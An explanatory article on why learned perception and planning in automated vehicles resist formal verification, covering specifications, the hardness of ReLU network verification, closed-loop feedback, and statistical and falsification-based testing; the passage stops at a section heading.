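# Verifying learned perception and planning: black-box limits and what can be extracted to make them white-box

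## What do learned perception and planning do, and what would it mean to verify them?

Automated cars, aircraft and robots need two abilities that engineers find hard to write down as rules. Perception turns sensor data, such as camera images, into estimates of what is nearby and where. Planning uses those estimates to choose an action or a path. Neural networks now do much of both jobs without hand-written rules. Engineers set up a large formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation. A learned planner is also called a policy.

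Verifying such a system means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every situation of a stated kind. Engineers have long done this for some hand-written programs, but it is much harder for learned components. Many researchers therefore try to extract something simpler from the network and reason about that.

### From the camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and a vehicle has stopped in its lane 40 metres ahead. The camera produces an image, which is a grid of numbers. A perception network converts the grid into a list of objects, which should include "vehicle, same lane, 40 metres, standing still". From this list, the planner computes a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, which here should end short of the vehicle. A controller converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering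 angle.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the same chain into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether the stopped vehicle is about to pull away. It is convenient to count prediction as part of planning, as *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) does.

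This modular design helps engineers locate faults. If the car fails to brake, they can check the object list to see whether the vehicle was missing or the planner produced a bad trajectory from a good list. They can also set requirements at each interface, for example that distance errors stay under two metres. Ullrich and colleagues note that fixed interfaces let engineers assure and update one module without redoing the whole car, though they expect this to get harder as prediction and planning start to feed back into each other. Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. If the perception network wrongly puts the vehicle at 60 metres, even a faultless planner will brake too late.

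The alternative is a single network that maps images to a trajectory, or straight to steering and braking. An early example, the 1989 road-following system ALVINN, had one hidden layer of 29 units between its sensor images and its steering output, according to Kapse. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in 2026, has 34 billion parameters, takes images from up to seven cameras, and outputs a trajectory and a written explanation for it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building single-network systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios that pure systems of this kind did not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, because its head start is in a different design.

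It is less clear how different the two companies' systems are. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people greatly exaggerate the contrast. The term "end-to-end" has also broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply it to any system whose parts learn together towards the final driving task, and many of those systems keep maps or object lists inside. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this kind. Training signals pass through the whole model, but the model also outputs objects and road elements in readable form, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. That layer still poses some of the same verification problem, because Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026)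 describes it as AI-based too.

For verification, what an architecture is called matters less than whether it produces a readable object list and whether the planner depends only on that list. In Waymo's model, perception passes learned numerical codes to planning along with the objects, so a proof that the list is correct would not cover those codes.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and sets the negative results to zero:

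$$h_k = \max(0,\; W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

Here $h_{k-1}$ is the layer's input list (the pixels, for the first layer), $W_k$ is a table of weights, $b_k$ is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. A unit that takes this maximum is called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The last layer usually omits the maximum. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each one. Driving networks also contain other operations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that most verification methods assume ReLU networks or something close to them.

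The smallest example is a toy planner with one unit. Let it take the car's speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to the stopped vehicle, and output a deceleration in metres per second squared:

$$a = \max(0,\; v - 0.25\,d)$$

At a speed of 15 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, the result is 5, so the car brakes firmly. At 80 metres the result is −5, so the car keeps its speed. It is easy to see what this planner does and why, but this becomes harder when many such calculations are stacked. Liu, Strong and colleagues observe in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that these networks compose simple arithmetic operations, yet it can be very hard to establish whether a particular network has a particular input-output property.

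### What a proof would cover

A specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must or must not do. For a network $f$ it usually has this form, which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also uses:

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

$X$ is the set of inputs in question and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. Verification proves the statement for every input in $X$, while testing checks only some of them.

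For the one-unit planner, let $X$ contain every speed from 10 to 15 metres per second and every distance from 5 to 20 metres, and let $Y$ contain every deceleration of at least 5. The sum $v - 0.25d$ grows with speed and shrinks with distance, so it is smallest at $v = 10$ and $d = 20$, where it equals exactly 5. This calculation proves the claim for all of the infinitely many situations in $X$. A million passed tests would be decent evidence for the same claim, but they would leave gaps between the tested points, and a large network can behave quite differently in those gaps.

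Falsification is a stronger kind of testing that directs the search towards an input that breaks the specification. Finding one such input shows that the specification doesn't hold, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it does. For this reason, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification with the methods that give weaker guarantees. Verifiers, the programs that carry out proofs, often look for counterexamples too, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. But a verifier covers all of $X$, so it can also prove that no counterexample exists.

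*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version of the system uses 45 small networks with 300 hidden units each. Each network takes in five numbers, including the distance and bearing of an intruding aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong left". One proof shows that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" for inputs within 0.28 of a certain point, on a rescaled measure of distance. The paper reports proofs for 177 such regions. In 125 of them the proof rules out every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it rules out only particular wrong ones. The proofs don't cover inputs outside these regions.

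$X$ is small when the input is five numbers. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Perception also usually lacks a specification, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that contain a stopped vehicle.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "don't know", typically because it calculates with ranges wider than the true ones, as *FAME* (2026) explains. For example, if a network outputs the difference between two units that always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, the true output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit finds that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot confirm that the output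 stays below 0.5. Engineers can tolerate some inconclusive answers, but not an unsound verifier, which might certify a planner that crashes.

### The closed loop

A proof about one input and one output establishes little about driving, because a car runs in a closed loop. Braking changes the speed and the distance, these change the next image, and the next image changes the next plan. People care that the car never hits the stopped vehicle, and that requirement concerns the whole sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues write a similar requirement for traffic lights, that the car's speed must fall to zero within three seconds whenever the light is red.

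The one-unit planner is simple enough to work out by hand. If the brakes respond at once and the measurements are perfect, the distance obeys this equation for as long as the car is braking:

$$d'' + d' + 0.25\,d = 0$$

Its solution shows that the car never touches the vehicle if the car's starting speed, in metres per second, is at most half the starting distance in metres. Starting 40 metres away at 15 metres per second is therefore safe.

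Now suppose the perception network overstates every distance by half, so that it reports 40 metres as 60. The planner is unchanged and its outputs are still correct for the inputs it receives, but the car now hits the vehicle after about 5.4 seconds, at 1 metre per second. Feedback lowers the impact speed because the planner brakes harder with each new reading, but it doesn't prevent the collision. A single frame wouldn't show that the car will collide or how fast it will be moving when it does.

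In an open-loop test, engineers compare the planned trajectory with a recording, and the recorded traffic does not react to the plan. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of six trajectories from Alpamayo 2 Super was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded path. NVIDIA also ran the model in closed-loop simulation on 913 scenes, because open-loop error cannot measure the collisions and road departures that develop after the model's first action.

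### Two meanings of "black box"

A black box is a component that people can judge only by its inputs and outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Rudin's example of a model that is secret but probably not complicated is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

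Engineers often call a component a white box simply because they have access to its internals. In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) describe a research car with a camera system that monitors the driver for drowsiness. They call this system a white box because they developed it themselves and can inspect and modify all of it. They reserve "black box" for closed units from outside suppliers. But the drowsiness detector relies on machine-learning models, and access to their weights does not explain why a given face is classified as drowsy. A stricter definition, which suits verification better, counts a component as a white box only if its steps are available and someone understands them well enough to reason about them.

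Developers have full access to many of the planners that people call black boxes. NVIDIA has even published the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, but inspecting those 34 billion numbers does not show why the model brakes. Access to the weights is still very useful, because it allows calculations like those in the ACAS Xu proofs, while query access allows only testing.

Understanding also comes in degrees. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the algorithm a program follows, knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and knowing what happened in one particular run. With open weights, the last takes little effort, because a developer can record every number in every layer while the network processes the image of the stopped vehicle. According to *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), we lack the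 first two kinds of knowledge about deep networks.

And understanding comes in parts. The controller in the example might be a page of textbook code, the planner a small network that a verifier can handle, and the perception network something that nobody can follow at all. It makes little sense to ask whether the whole car is a white box. A more useful question is what partial information engineers can extract from each learned component, meaning anything that describes some of its behaviour or workings. Researchers have gone after several kinds:

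- Failure rules state the conditions under which a component goes wrong, for instance that the perception network misses stopped vehicles when the sun is low.
- A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the component during a proof, such as "the true distance, plus or minus three metres" in place of the network that estimates distance from images.
- Decision trees and short programs, which a training procedure fits to the planner's outputs, restate its behaviour as rules that a person can follow line by line.
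- Concepts are meaningful quantities, such as whether the vehicle ahead is moving, that researchers can read out of the numbers inside the network.
- An algorithm, the most ambitious target, is the actual sequence of steps by which the weights turn an input into a plan, and researchers try to recover it by reverse engineering.

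## Why do learned components resist verification?

Learned components are hard to verify for six reasons. There may be no specification to check the component against, engineers cannot tell how it behaves by reading its code, the calculations needed to verify it can take impossibly long, and its inputs are too numerous and varied to describe. Its outputs also affect its later inputs, and each retraining produces a new function to check. Extracting something simpler from the network helps greatly with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

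### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state which images contain a pedestrian. No known formula over pixel values covers a person in a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a parked van and someone pushing a bicycle at night, while excluding statues and posters. Anyone with such a formula could apply it directly to the camera image and would hardly need to train a network. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

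Planning is easier to specify than perception. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observe that learned control usually has requirements that engineers can state mathematically. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. One property applies when the intruding aircraft is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and much slower than the aircraft running the network. Distance and speed are inputs to the network, so a few inequalities define the set $X$. Such properties still capture only part of what people want from a planner. A planner that never moved the car, for instance, would satisfy a requirement not to drive into anything.

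The closest thing perception has to a specification is its training data, which Marko and colleagues describe as an implicit specification. They write that perception would ideally detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions", but they don't see how to express that in a formal language. A million correctly labelled images specify the right answer for those images, but not for any others.

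Dreossi and colleagues specify the whole system instead. In one of their simulations, a car had to get around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The car was required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes. A program can check this requirement without referring to pixels because the simulator stores the position of every object. An automatic search through variations of the scene found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

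A system-level requirement also weighs errors by their consequences. Marko and colleagues point out that misclassifying a pedestrian in front of the car can matter far more than misclassifying a house well away from the street. But verifying such a requirement takes a model of the roads, traffic, weather and camera, and the result holds only for the world this model describes. Dreossi and colleagues list modeling the environment as a separate challenge, because designers may not even know how many other road users there will be.

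Extraction cannot supply the missing definition of a pedestrian, because even a perfect account of how a network recognises pedestrians would describe what the network counts as one, including its mistakes. Extraction can give engineers something easier to write requirements about, such as a surrogate that estimates distance to within three metres, but they must then show that the bound holds for real images.

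### The code does not show the behaviour

In ordinary software, an engineer can open the source code and find the rule that makes the car brake. Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *Verification of the learned model* that this fails for machine learning because a system's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. The same program could run a good pedestrian detector, a bad one, or a network that identifies birds. Only the weights differ, so a reviewer could approve every line of code without learning which of these networks the car uses.

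Coverage of branches loses its meaning too. Safety engineers often require tests that send a program down both sides of every branch, since a branch usually marks a distinction that some programmer thought important. In a network, the only branch may be the comparison with zero inside the ReLU function, and one image will typically exercise both sides of it thousands of times. Engineers could treat every unit as a branch of its own, but the units need not mark meaningful distinctions either. Katz and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units whose output always equals its input. It amounts to this formula:

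$$\max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,-x) = x$$

The formula has one case for positive $x$ and another for negative $x$, yet the behaviour is the same in both.

Conventional tools remain useful for the code around the network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a standard bug finder on the C and C++ code of YOLO, an object-recognition system. The tool reported memory leaks, as well as unchecked memory operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network. Fixing such faults makes a car safer, but even with flawless code, YOLO would miss pedestrians if training had produced poor weights.

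Extraction addresses this obstacle more directly than the other five. If engineers distil a planner into a decision tree, reviewers can read its branches, and branch coverage is a meaningful measure of testing again. But the network may behave differently from the tree they reviewed.

### A network can hide a logic puzzle

To verify a ReLU network, a program has to decide whether any input in $X$ leads to an output outside $Y$. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here a "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the counterexample can serve as the proof. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method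 for solving every problem in NP.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is itself NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then a single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

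The clause is false only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, in which case the ReLU receives 1 and $y$ is 0. Otherwise the clause is true, the ReLU receives zero or less and $y$ is exactly 1. A last unit adds the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses, and the total is $m$ only if every clause is true.

Network inputs can also be fractions, which would wreck this construction. If every variable is ½, the three terms in any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause passes, even in a formula that no choice of true and false can satisfy. The network therefore gets one more output for each variable:

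$$b = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $b$ rises from 0 to ½ at the midpoint and then falls back to 0, so within this range $b$ is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Suppose $X$ contains all inputs with values from 0 to 1, and the verifier must determine whether any of them makes every $b$ equal 0 and the clause total equal $m$. If it finds such an input, the input's values solve the puzzle, and if it proves that none exists, the puzzle has no solution.

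The original proof used a different formula to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it allows every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement is the formula for $b$ with the sign reversed. They also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the thing to check, without showing that its numbers can be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass on their input instead of returning zero. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a routine method for systems of linear inequalities, quickly determines whether a matching input exists.

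This repair also shows where the difficulty comes from. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues reported that working through the patterns one by one is practical only for very small networks. Their own solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, and it proved several properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 of them. NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case, and nobody trains a collision-avoidance network to contain logic puzzles. What it rules out, unless P equals NP, is a sound and complete verifier that is quick on every network. (P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly.)

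Sälzer and Lange proved that the verification problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard when each weight and constant must be either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

A suitable extracted model can avoid this explosion in the number of cases. A decision tree with 1,000 leaves has only 1,000 cases, and if its tests are linear, each case is easy to check. But proving that the tree matches the network on every input still requires analyzing the network, which is just as hard in the worst case. Engineers can avoid this proof only if the car runs the tree instead of the network.

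### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness alone does not establish how long the worst case takes. Researchers used to fill this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

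The encoding extends this bound to networks. In Sälzer and Lange's version with one hidden layer, a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses becomes a network with $2n + m$ ReLUs, and a known lemma lets one assume that $m$ is at most a constant multiple of $n$. If ETH is true, verification therefore takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. A better method than checking every activation pattern could then reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

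In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that ETH is false. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

so the exponent is $n$ multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that beats every bound of the form $2^{cn}$. An internal Claude model found its core without human input, and the proof exists in a form that the Lean proof checker can verify. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that a simpler refutation had appeared.

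Lower bounds for verification that assumed ETH have therefore lost their support. They could still be true. As Computational Complexity points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. One reason to expect no sudden speed-up in verification is that, according to the same post, OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of picking some of $n$ given numbers so that they add up to a target. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

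Subset Sum is even easier to encode in a ReLU network than 3-SAT. The formula for $b$ forces each input to be 0 or 1, and one more output adds up the chosen numbers, so the encoding takes two ReLUs per number. A verifier whose worst-case time grew more slowly than any exponential in the number of ReLUs would therefore be a major advance on Subset Sum as well. The October algorithms do not achieve this.

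They also do not make existing tools faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so a formula that large could not fit into any computer.

Verification is still NP-complete, because the proof never used ETH, and whether P equals NP is still open. Extending the new speed-up to all of NP would take a far faster 3-SAT algorithm, according to Computational Complexity. The argument for worst-case hardness now depends mainly on the belief that P and NP differ. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief: many people have failed to find a quick algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a quick algorithm for one would make all of NP easy. Gasarch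 had already found the second reason more compelling, and the first seems weaker after October, because years of failed attempts also made ETH look plausible.

### Too many images, and no way to describe the right ones

The enormous number of images a camera can produce doesn't by itself prevent a proof. The calculation for the one-unit braking planner covered infinitely many speeds and distances in a few lines. The number of cases is a bigger problem for testing. Marko and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to test every combination of conditions a car might meet, even within the limited setting its makers designed it for.

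A proof becomes difficult earlier, when someone has to define the input set $X$. Most possible images look like random static. Images of real roads are a tiny, irregular subset of all possible images, and nobody has a formula for that subset.

Researchers often verify a learned component only on a small neighbourhood of images around one recorded image. If each of the 1.8 million values in an image may go up or down by one level out of 256, the neighbourhood contains up to $3^{1{,}800{,}000}$ images, all of which look the same to a person. But it won't normally contain the same scene from a metre further back, or in rain, because those differences change many pixel values by much more than one level.

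A proof of pointwise robustness shows that the output stays the same for every input in a neighbourhood around a given one. Khlaaf and Ryan object that it is hard to choose meaningful neighbourhoods and that engineers cannot list in advance all the images that need one. They find it unclear whether such proofs provide any assurance. That seems too harsh, because a proof over the right neighbourhood can rule out a known kind of failure for a particular image. Marko and colleagues, for example, mention experiments in which changing a single pixel fooled a vision algorithm. But even a collection of such proofs provides little assurance about images from a new street.

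Describing the scene instead of the pixels makes the problem much smaller. Dreossi and colleagues use features such as the position, heading and type of each vehicle. Ten vehicles with two coordinates and a heading each come to 30 numbers. A renderer then has to turn the numbers into images, so the analysis excludes anything the renderer cannot draw, such as an unusual reflection on a wet road. Extraction offers a similar reduction if researchers can summarise a network's distance error in terms of variables such as distance and light level, because $X$ then becomes a short list of ranges.

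Neither approach deals with situations that nobody thought of. Marko and colleagues give the example of a cyclist on a motorway, which designers might leave out because cycling there is illegal.

### Feedback leads to unfamiliar inputs

A proof about single decisions can stop applying almost as soon as the car starts moving. The proof about the one-unit planner, for example, covered only speeds from 10 to 15 metres per second, and a car braking as hard as the proof guarantees leaves that range within a second.

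To cover the whole journey, a proof needs a set of states that the car never leaves. The one-unit planner has such a set, namely all states in which the speed $v$ is at most half the distance $d$ (in metres and seconds). Let $w = 0.5\,d - v$ be the margin. While the car brakes, and if the measurements are perfect, the margin obeys

$$w' = -0.5\,w$$

A quantity that follows this equation shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. If the perception network overestimates distances by 50%, the equation changes and the car can leave the set.

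Images make the problem worse, because a steering error changes what the camera records next. A network might learn to steer from recordings of human drivers, who mostly keep to the middle of the lane. If a small error leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right at 15 metres per second, it drifts about 13 centimetres every second and is 65 centimetres off centre after five seconds. The lane markings now look different from those in nearly all the training images. The network's outputs become less reliable just when the car needs a correction, and the next error may push it further out. An open-loop test would miss this, because every recorded image comes from the path the human drove.

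Feedback can also correct errors, as it partly did in the braking example. Whether errors shrink or grow depends on the combination of network, planner and vehicle, so engineers cannot determine this by examining the network alone.

Extracting a simple bound on the perception network's error makes the loop easier to analyze. Engineers can use the bound in place of the network and combine it with the planner and the equations of motion to calculate how the car could move over time. But the bound has to hold in the states that errors lead to, where engineers usually have the least data.

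### Retraining voids earlier proofs

Carmakers will keep changing their networks. Marko and colleagues, writing in 2020, cite new traffic signs, newly discovered faults and pedestrians suddenly wearing masks as reasons. They warn that a fix can have side effects on functions that engineers had already proved correct, so the vehicle may need certifying again.

A proof about a network applies to only one set of weights. If retraining changes the 0.25 in the one-unit planner to 0.26, the deceleration at a speed of 10 metres per second and a distance of 20 metres falls from 5 to 4.8, and the property proved earlier no longer holds. In ordinary software, an engineer who edits the braking code can often keep the proofs about the steering code. Training tends to change all of a network's weights together, so there is no unchanged part that an old proof could still cover.

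If the proof is automatic, engineers can rerun the verifier after retraining the network, and the obstacle is mostly computing time. Extraction may make re-verification harder, because people who have spent months identifying concepts in a network or reconstructing its algorithm need to check whether their findings still hold for the new weights. A program that replaces the network is much easier to maintain, because an engineer can change one rule and see what else depends on it.

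Marko and colleagues also suggest a separate safety supervisor, which watches the learned component and switches the car to a safe mode when it detects a violation. A proof about the supervisor still holds after the learned component is retrained, if the supervisor does not take inputs from that component.

### Would a perfect solver be enough?

Scale is part of the reason learned components resist verification, but faster solvers may not be enough. Researchers could state what they wanted from the small ACAS Xu networks and then prove much of it, but large networks strain current tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

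Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A solver that instantly answered every question of the form "does $f(x)$ lie in $Y$ for all $x$ in $X$?" would make the time limit irrelevant, but someone would still have to write the property.

Engineers could try to verify a pedestrian detector on neighbourhoods of labelled images, but the result would not cover images outside those neighbourhoods. They could try to prove that the detector always agrees with a second, trusted detector, but a detector that passed would also make the second detector's mistakes. They could also try to verify it on every image that a renderer can produce from a scene containing a pedestrian. This option is the most promising of the three because the renderer's input specifies where the pedestrian is, but the result would cover only rendered pedestrians.

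The best case for the scale view relies on Dreossi and colleagues' move to whole-system requirements. "The car never hits anyone" is easy to write down, and a perfect solver could prove it for every situation that a detailed simulator can represent. That would be far more than anyone can prove today, and it would also account for feedback and retraining, at least inside the simulator. But no solver can calculate from the network and the simulator whether the simulator includes everything on real roads that can make the car fail, because that depends on facts about the roads.

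Scale roughly explains why planners that take a few measured quantities as input resist verification, but it doesn't explain why perception does. Even with a perfect solver, extraction would still help people decide what to ask it. An engineer who learned that the cone detector was sensitive to the colour of the background behind the cones would know to include orange cars in the input set $X$.

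## What can testing from the outside establish?

Engineers can test a black box by giving it inputs, or running it in simulated traffic, and recording what it does. This is their only option when a supplier keeps a network secret, and often the only practical one when a network is very large. Such tests can establish an upper limit on how often a component fails, and can reveal particular failures and the conditions that tend to produce them, but they fall short of verification.

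### How many failure-free tests are enough?

Suppose engineers draw $n$ scenes at random from those a car will meet, and the car handles all of them correctly. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that it fails in a random scene. If the scenes are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A car with failure rate $p$ has a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so $p$ is about $3/n$. A car with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. After 3,000 scenes without a failure, for example, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000 scenes.

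This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible images, which makes random testing attractive for perception. But showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the calculation to road deaths. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one trial, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and so about 8.8 billion miles.

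Driverless cars have now covered the smaller of these distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, its cars passed 275 million in about July.

Waymo's figures don't show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Showing that would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, outside the areas and dates in Waymo's figures, in which another car struck the man first. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

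The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

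A bigger problem is that the $3/n$ bound requires the same system in every trial, but Waymo pools miles from many software releases. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* still finds it useful to calculate as if the software had never changed, because a claim that fails even under this ideal assumption is clearly too optimistic. The contributor also prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence engineers already had, since they always know something about a car before putting it on the road.

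The trials must also resemble future driving. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, warn that repeated miles on the same quiet highways quickly become less informative. Even when the trials are representative, an average can hide places where risk is concentrated. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still have a fault like the one Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

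### Searching for failures

Random tests spend most of their time on easy scenes, and harder scenes can expose faults much sooner. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) has 5,800 simulated test scenarios built around individual traffic signs, and a program for each rule that detects violations. In some scenarios, the shortest route to the destination was illegal. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The scores were low partly because nobody had given those planners explicit traffic rules. One planner's score rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after the researchers gave it the signs as inputs and trained it on drives that complied.

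Falsification automates the search for hard scenes. Engineers start with a scenario description, often a program in a language such as Scenic, that leaves some details to chance. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2019) includes one for a car that juts out from a striped traffic island. The program picks a time between 6:00 and 18:00, turns the car by up to 90 degrees either way and places it 5 to 20 metres from the camera. Each run produces one concrete scene. A simulator then renders the scene as images and, in a closed-loop test, simulates a whole drive from it.

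A monitor then calculates a robustness score, which is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it broke it. The size of the score shows how close the result was. Take the one-unit braking planner from earlier, 40 metres from a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second, and require it to stay at least 2 metres away for the first five seconds. If $d(t)$ is the distance after $t$ seconds, the score is

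$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 5} d(t) - 2$$

With perfect perception the score is 3.3. If the perception network overstates every distance by 20%, the score falls to 1.1. At 30% it is 0.1, and at 40% it is −0.7, a violation. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for the first three settings, but the score falls across them, so an optimiser minimising it would keep increasing the error.

VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues used to find the crash with the orange car, offers several optimisers for choosing test scenes. The cross-entropy method shifts its sampling towards scenes that scored badly, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next scene. In another experiment, VerifAI tested a neural network that balanced a pole on a cart, varying the cart's starting position and the pole's mass and length. The network broke the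 specification in 38 of 1,000 simulations, although it looked robust.

These searches can miss violations that exist. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that robustness scores are generally non-smooth and non-convex, so they can have sharp kinks and many separate low points. Most tools therefore rely on heuristics, which can get stuck. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selected requirements that a common heuristic broke in 55% to 90% of runs. A single run of that search would therefore miss an existing violation 10% to 45% of the time.

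### A falsification study with two simulators

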